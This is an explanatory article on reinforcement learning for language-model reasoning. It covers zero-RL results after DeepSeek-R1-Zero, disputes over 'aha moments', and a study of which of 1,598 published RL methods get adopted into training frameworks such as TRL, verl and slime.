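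Longer responses weren't always better. Mistral-7B's responses grew longer because the model had started to produce gibberish in several languages until it hit the length limit. GRPO also divides the loss by response length, which can make wrong answers longer, as Liu and colleagues had argued.

DeepSeek had highlighted an "aha moment" during training, when the model began to stop and reconsider what it had written. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, and found that it wrote phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did this more often, but its responses with self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

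That is a good reason to doubt that reinforcement learning created the behaviour from scratch, but results from other base models suggest that it can add a lot. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for four habits in the responses, such as checking a result or backtracking after a mistake. These habits were common in Qwen2.5-7B and 32B from the start and hardly changed during training. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from almost none of the responses to about half.

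The results depend on how researchers count reasoning habits. Many searched for words such as "wait" and "however". In DeepSeek-Math-7B the frequency of such words stayed flat, but counts made using GPT-4o showed a clear rise in the habits themselves. Hu and colleagues used keywords and found that correct responses containing them were longer than the average response. This is partly automatic, because a long response has more chances to contain a word like "however". *DAPO* reports that Qwen2.5-32B showed virtually no reflection early in training, which is hard to reconcile with Zeng and colleagues' counts for the same base model. DAPO's claim is based on a few examples, so the counts are probably more reliable.

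### Gains that depend on the starting point

The choice of prompt template can greatly change how much the same training appears to improve a model. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics tests before training. It averaged 7.9% with DeepSeek's R1 template, 24.2% with Qwen's own template, and 33.1% with no template. After reinforcement learning, all three versions reached about 40%, so a paper could report a gain of 32 points with the R1 template or seven with no template. Much of the larger gain would be ability that the R1 template had suppressed before training.

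Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included question-and-answer text in pretraining, so these "base" models may already have learned to answer questions. Their experiments with Llama-3.2-3B support the view that pretraining largely determines how much reinforcement learning can improve a model. Reinforcement learning barely improved the original Llama model, but it helped far more after additional pretraining on mathematics.

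Some evidence suggests that training does more than make the base model's good answers more frequent. If that were its only effect, the base model should catch up with the trained model when given enough attempts. Zeng and colleagues measured how often at least one of $k$ attempts was correct for Mistral-Small-24B. The base model was still at least 13 points behind the trained model at every $k$ they tried, up to 128.

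They also found that rewarding strict formatting, as DeepSeek had, could harm training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when every response without a boxed answer got a reward of −1, since many of its correct answers weren't in boxes. Supervised training before reinforcement learning also hurt. Mistral-Small-24B averaged 49.6 when reinforcement learning started from the base model, but 34.4 when it started after 1,000 steps of supervised training on a general chat dataset. This seems to contradict Limozin and colleagues, but they used long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which don't seem to teach the model to stop exploring the way short answers do.

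### Zero RL in 2026

Newer results are far above 50% on AIME 2024. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied the R1-Zero method to a trillion-parameter base model from Ant Group, using AReaL and 320 H200s. HMMT, which appears in the table, is a competition for school students that is harder than AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9 | – | – |
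| Ring-Zero, first stage | 89.1 | 84.2 | 66.2 |
| Ring-Zero, best version | 94.1 | 93.2 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 95.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 98.3 | 96.7 |

Only the first stage is close to what DeepSeek did. Tang and colleagues then had the model shorten its own correct solutions, fine-tuned the base model on the shortened versions, and restarted reinforcement learning. For the harder problems, they replaced the rule-based check with an AI judge. They still used no human-written solutions.

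Some of Tang and colleagues' choices contradict the 2025 recipes. In their tests on a 104B model, training collapsed without a KL penalty, whereas Hu and colleagues had got their best results without one. The number of policy updates per batch could explain this, along with the loss function. Hu and colleagues made one update per batch, while Tang and colleagues made up to 16 and used a loss that strengthens rare tokens. After the self-distillation stage, Tang and colleagues dropped the penalty too. They also went back to averaging the loss within each response, because responses had grown uncontrollably long without it. Liu and colleagues and the DAPO team had both blamed that averaging for excessive length.

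Tang and colleagues used the bypass method for the importance ratio, which had failed in the VeXact comparison, but they left out PPO's clip and capped the weight at 5. Training stayed stable, which fits the suspicion that the clip contributed to the earlier failure.

Tang and colleagues also compared GRPO and DAPO on the 104B model, using the same data and learning rate. This was an independent test of DAPO's algorithm, but not of the original 32B run. DAPO learned faster than GRPO, as its developers had said, but it was more prone to entropy collapse, the problem that clip-higher was meant to solve. One comparison on a different kind of model doesn't refute the original result, but it is a reason not to assume that clip-higher generally prevents entropy collapse.

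Only part of DAPO has become standard practice. By default, TRL uses DAPO's token-level loss and, like DAPO, applies no KL penalty, but it does not use clip-higher.

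## How does a published method get into a framework?

Clip-higher isn't TRL's default, but all seven frameworks that Pan studied offer it as an option, so users can turn it on by changing one setting. Otherwise, they would have to rewrite the loss function themselves and recheck it after every library update.

Hugging Face's recipe for GSPO uses one setting to move the importance ratio from single tokens to whole responses and two to set the clip limits. Hugging Face also warns that GSPO has no effect if the trainer makes only one update per batch, which is TRL's default. A user who keeps that default could therefore report using GSPO without having trained with it.

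A method spreads much further as a default, because it then applies to everyone who doesn't change the setting. TRL turns on truncated importance sampling whenever a user generates with vLLM, so many people now correct for the training-inference mismatch without having heard of it. The default also reaches users of Unsloth and Axolotl. Very few methods become defaults. Of the 1,598 papers in Pan's count, only one has supplied an unconditional default, apparently *DAPO* with its token-level loss.

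### 37 methods out of 1,598

Pan, at the University of Melbourne, searched the titles and abstracts of 139,135 computer science preprints from January 2025 to June 2026 for language models and reinforcement learning, and 6,939 matched. Of these, 1,598 proposed a general training method, meaning their main contribution was a new or changed part of reinforcement learning that wasn't tied to one task.

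Pan's program searched the seven codebases' histories for these methods using a table of names, because frameworks can name the same method differently. Clip-higher, for example, is "epsilon_high" in TRL and "clip_ratio_high" in verl. The program found 28 of the general methods, and a search for papers cited in the code added nine more, for a total of 37, or 2.3%.

That rate looks fairly reliable. A manual check of 200 papers confirmed the labels on 188, and adding four more frameworks would raise the rate only to 2.4%. However, the rate includes many papers that had little time to be noticed. Frameworks had adopted 31 of the 769 methods from 2025, but only 6 of the 829 from the first half of 2026.

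To compare periods fairly, Pan counted how many methods from each quarter reached a framework within 180 days. Over five quarters, the number of new methods rose from 72 to 386, but the number that did so stayed between 5 and 7, so the share fell from 6.9% to 1.3%. Frameworks were adding more methods, but researchers were publishing them much faster. Counting older papers too, the number of general methods that frameworks added for the first time rose from 3 in early 2025 to 10 in the last quarter of that year.

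Methods that get into a framework usually do so quickly. GSPO reached TRL three days after its paper appeared, and verl, OpenRLHF, ROLL and slime within a week. Another 43 papers proposed a general method that month, but only two of those methods reached any of the seven frameworks. Among methods that got in, the median wait was 30 days.

### What the included papers have in common

Pan compared the 31 included papers from 2025 with 150 randomly chosen papers from the same year that no framework had included:

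| Feature of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model of at least 30B parameters | 41% | 10% |
| Changed a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing loss | 29% | 9% |
| Added a training stage or another model | 26% | 53% |
| Had an author from industry | 90% | 64% |
| Set out to fix a training failure the authors had seen | 84% | 70% |
| Released training code | 44% | 44% |

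By a rough calculation from the shares in the first row, frameworks included methods from about 15% of the 2025 papers that trained a large model and under 3% of the rest, so even most methods tested at scale were left out.

Somewhat surprisingly, releasing code made no difference, perhaps because someone has to rewrite a method for each framework anyway.

Favouritism by the companies that maintain the frameworks explains little of the pattern. These companies produced 32% of the included papers and 15% of the others, but only five papers in the comparison got into their own company's framework. When Pan removed every paper from these companies, 6 of the 19 remaining included papers had trained a large model, compared with 9 of the 119 others. The gap remains, although six papers is a small number to base it on.

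Whether a method gets into a framework also depends on which part of training it changes. Frameworks included 10 of 187 methods for clipping, off-policy correction or loss aggregation, but only 4 of 554 for choosing rollouts or assigning credit to individual steps. Some of this difference may come from how Pan counted, because users can often put sampling and reward logic in their own scripts, where a search for framework options won't find it.

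### Most methods are never proposed

Pan searched all 26,960 issues, discussions and pull requests (proposed code changes that a maintainer can merge) in the seven projects and found that maintainers had declined or redirected proposals for only 12 of the other 1,561 methods. The search found no mention of the paper for 1,500 methods and only a passing mention for another 21. Searching by the methods' names as well lowered the unmentioned share only from 96% to 95%.

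That leaves 40 methods that somebody proposed or requested, in 48 threads. Of the 28 pull requests, 17 were still open after a median of 196 days, and in 13 of those nobody who had previously merged code into the project had replied. The refusal rate is technically low, but for the person who wrote the code, six months without a reply has much the same effect as a refusal.

A method seems more likely to be added once someone has written the code. Pan counted 88 pull requests adding recent methods that were merged and 28 that weren't. These counts overstate the odds, because maintainers opened 29 of the 88 themselves, and people presumably write code mainly for methods they expect to be accepted.

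The person who adds a method to a framework is often not its inventor, and a method seems to need interested outsiders to spread widely. Among methods that at least three frameworks offer, named people outside the paper's author list made 40 of 70 additions, and the papers' authors made six. Pan couldn't identify who made most of the others.

### What each project asks for

The projects also differ a lot in whom they let in and what they do with everyone else. In this table, a maintainer is anyone who had merged a pull request in the project before:

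| Framework | Recent methods added | Median days after publication | Merged pull requests opened by maintainers | Proposals for methods no framework has | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 30 | 25 | 1 of 27 | 20 | 12 open, 7 lapsed |
| TRL | 24 | 35 | 13 of 23 | 18 | 10 declined or redirected, 3 open, 2 lapsed |
| AReaL | 14 | 170 | 3 of 13 | 1 | 1 lapsed |
| NeMo-RL | 14 | 167 | 2 of 13 | 2 | 2 open |
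| ROLL | 12 | 99 | – | 0 | – |
| slime | 11 | 64 | 6 of 7 | 4 | 2 redirected, 2 open |
| OpenRLHF | 9 | 34 | 4 of 5 | 3 | 3 open |

TRL's maintainers promise not to break users' code in the stable tier between major versions, but make no such promise for the experimental tier. Hugging Face warns on its *Experimental* page that bugs in experimental code may also go unfixed. A researcher who uses an experimental trainer as a baseline should probably check it more carefully than a stable one.

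Hugging Face says TRL has two tiers because the field moves so fast. Refusing immature methods would make TRL irrelevant within months, while putting them all in the stable tier would keep breaking the projects that depend on it. The experimental tier also lets TRL remove methods. Of 114 additions of recent methods in the seven frameworks, only four were later permanently removed, and three were experimental trainers in TRL.

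To be promoted, a method needs a stable interface and visible interest from users. Maintainers can help by making its code easier to maintain. TRL maintainer Quentin Gallouédec (qgallouedec) described 12 more pull requests in version 1.3 that brought the KTO code closer to the DPO code, and said these changes put KTO near promotion. According to Hugging Face, a trainer for distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities, had become stable by August 2026.

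Visible interest is a weak signal, though. Users requested DAPO's dynamic sampling more than any other method, but it drew only eight requests across all seven frameworks in 21 months. It gave the largest gain in the DAPO team's own experiments, and six of the frameworks have it, but Hugging Face still marks it as unsupported in TRL. In at least one thread, TRL's maintainers also considered whether other frameworks had a method, which would favor methods that are already popular.

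verl is the most open to outsiders. Many methods go into its repository of recipes, where verl enforces only formatting and style checks on contributors' code. This lets the project accept a lot without having to maintain it all. The drawback is that recipes age. One version of the recipe for FlowRL, a method that matches the distribution of rewards, installs verl 0.4.0, although verl has since reached 0.9.1. Combining two recipes could mean porting one of them first. Code that the developers plan to merge into the library stays in an experimental folder of the main repository instead.

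slime's rules are narrower. *Contributing to slime* says that the roadmap must first fit Z.ai's internal needs, and rules out features that neither automated tests nor the company's routine training can verify. Complete reproductions of a paper belong in separate repositories, which the project is happy to link to. This is frustrating for an outside researcher, but it is hard to call unreasonable after the bugs in DeepSpeed and OpenRLHF, which survived for months in code that many people ran.

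NeMo-RL's reviewers asked for training results in 8 of the 13 merged pull requests. NVIDIA's *CI/CD* page describes several levels of tests, and the most resource-intensive level includes convergence tests. Outside contributors need an NVIDIA developer to start the tests on their pull requests, and a daily job closes inactive pull requests.

Asking for experimental results can also keep out a correct change. In June 2025 a NeMo-RL developer implemented Tang and Munos's correction to the KL gradient as an optional setting, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A short training run was unlikely to show one, since the error matters only once the policy is far from the reference model. A year later, a fix to the KL code applied the corrected gradient to every run with a KL penalty.

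### Evidence or attention?

The favourable reading of all this is that the frameworks filter sensibly. Some failures appear mainly in long runs or large models, so a method tested at 30B parameters has passed a harder test than one tested at 1.5B. The failures that papers say they address give this some support:

| Failure named in the abstract | Methods | Included |
|---|---|---|
| Instability in mixture-of-experts models | 6 | 4 |
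| Extreme importance ratios | 18 | 5 |
| Training-inference mismatch | 20 | 3 |
| Entropy collapse | 87 | 4 |
| Drift in response length | 167 | 5 |
| Loss of diversity | 156 | 2 |
| Sparse reward | 218 | 4 |

The failures at the top are the ones people meet in large or asynchronous systems. Users also named the mismatch more often than any other failure in the projects' issues, while Pan found no reports of sparse reward or loss of diversity. So the methods chosen for frameworks seem to address real problems, at least more often than methods in the literature as a whole do.

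It is much less clear that maintainers choose the best method for each problem. Contributors had shown training results in about 30% of both merged and unmerged pull requests (26 of 88 and 9 of 28), but someone other than the proposer had replied in 81% of the merged threads and only 50% of the unmerged ones. Three days is also too short for anyone to repeat a large training run independently, so whoever added GSPO to TRL had to rely on the paper and on the reputation of Alibaba's Qwen team. The maintainers of scikit-learn, a general machine learning library, normally wait until a method is three years old and has 200 citations, though a rule like that would have kept GRPO out of every framework until 2027.

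The less favourable reading is therefore probably closer to the truth. Whether a method gets in depends mainly on whether anyone notices it enough to write the code, which favours well-known laboratories with large clusters. This bias mostly arises before maintainers are involved, since 96% of the unsuccessful methods never reached them in public. Small changes to the loss have the further advantage of fitting into one configuration field, but pull requests for them changed a median of 88 lines, about the same as the 80 for new loss terms.

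Pan's data can't establish what causes the large-model gap, because the study only observes which papers got in, and groups that can train a 30B model also tend to have more staff, better contacts and broader experiments. The gap remains among papers with an industry author, where 10 of 25 large-model papers got in, compared with 11 of 90 others, but "industry" covers both Alibaba and a five-person start-up. Pan is the study's only author, a single reader coded the thread discussions, and private chat groups leave no public record.

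Being included everywhere doesn't prove that a method works, either, as the mixed results for clip-higher suggest.

### What large-model developers say they used

Inclusion also says nothing about how often people turn an option on. The nearest evidence comes from the 13 reports on large open-weight models in which Pan had looked for the names of frameworks. Pan also searched them for the 13 recent methods that at least three frameworks include:

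| Method | Frameworks offering it, of seven | Reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level loss | 5 | MiniMax-M1, GLM-4.5 and LongCat-Flash-Thinking used it |
| Dynamic sampling | 6 | MiniMax-M1 and GLM-4.5 used it, LongCat-Flash-Thinking used a variant |
| Overlong filtering or penalty | 5 | MiniMax-M1 used it, and LongCat-Flash-Thinking in some form |
| Clip-higher | 7 | LongCat-Flash-Thinking used it, MiniMax-M1 tried it and dropped it |
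| Dr. GRPO | 6 | LongCat-Flash-Thinking used it |
| GSPO | 7 | LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 used it |
| CISPO | 6 | MiniMax-M1 introduced it, MiniMax-M2 used it |
| Masked importance sampling | 6 | Ring-1T introduced it, Nemotron 3 Ultra used it, Ling and Ring 2.6 used a variant |
| Truncated importance sampling | 6 | Ring-1T tried it for comparison |
| Rollout routing replay | 5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 used a variant |
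| REINFORCE++ | 5 | None |
| SAPO | 3 | None |
| GDPO | 3 | None |

(CISPO caps a token's importance weight instead of dropping its gradient, SAPO replaces the hard clip with a gradual one, and GDPO normalises several rewards separately.)

Six of the 13 reports describe using at least one of the methods. The counts are surely too low, because the gpt-oss report gives no detail and the sample doesn't include Qwen3, whose developers invented GSPO. Four reports also describe removing the KL penalty, which every framework allows.

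The methods in the reports overlap with those most frameworks offer, but Pan can't tell which came first, because the study used only the latest version of each report. For two methods, the dates suggest that the frameworks followed the large laboratories. GSPO came from Qwen, and masked importance sampling came from Ant Group's work on Ring-1T. Each was in a public framework within three weeks of the paper that introduced it.
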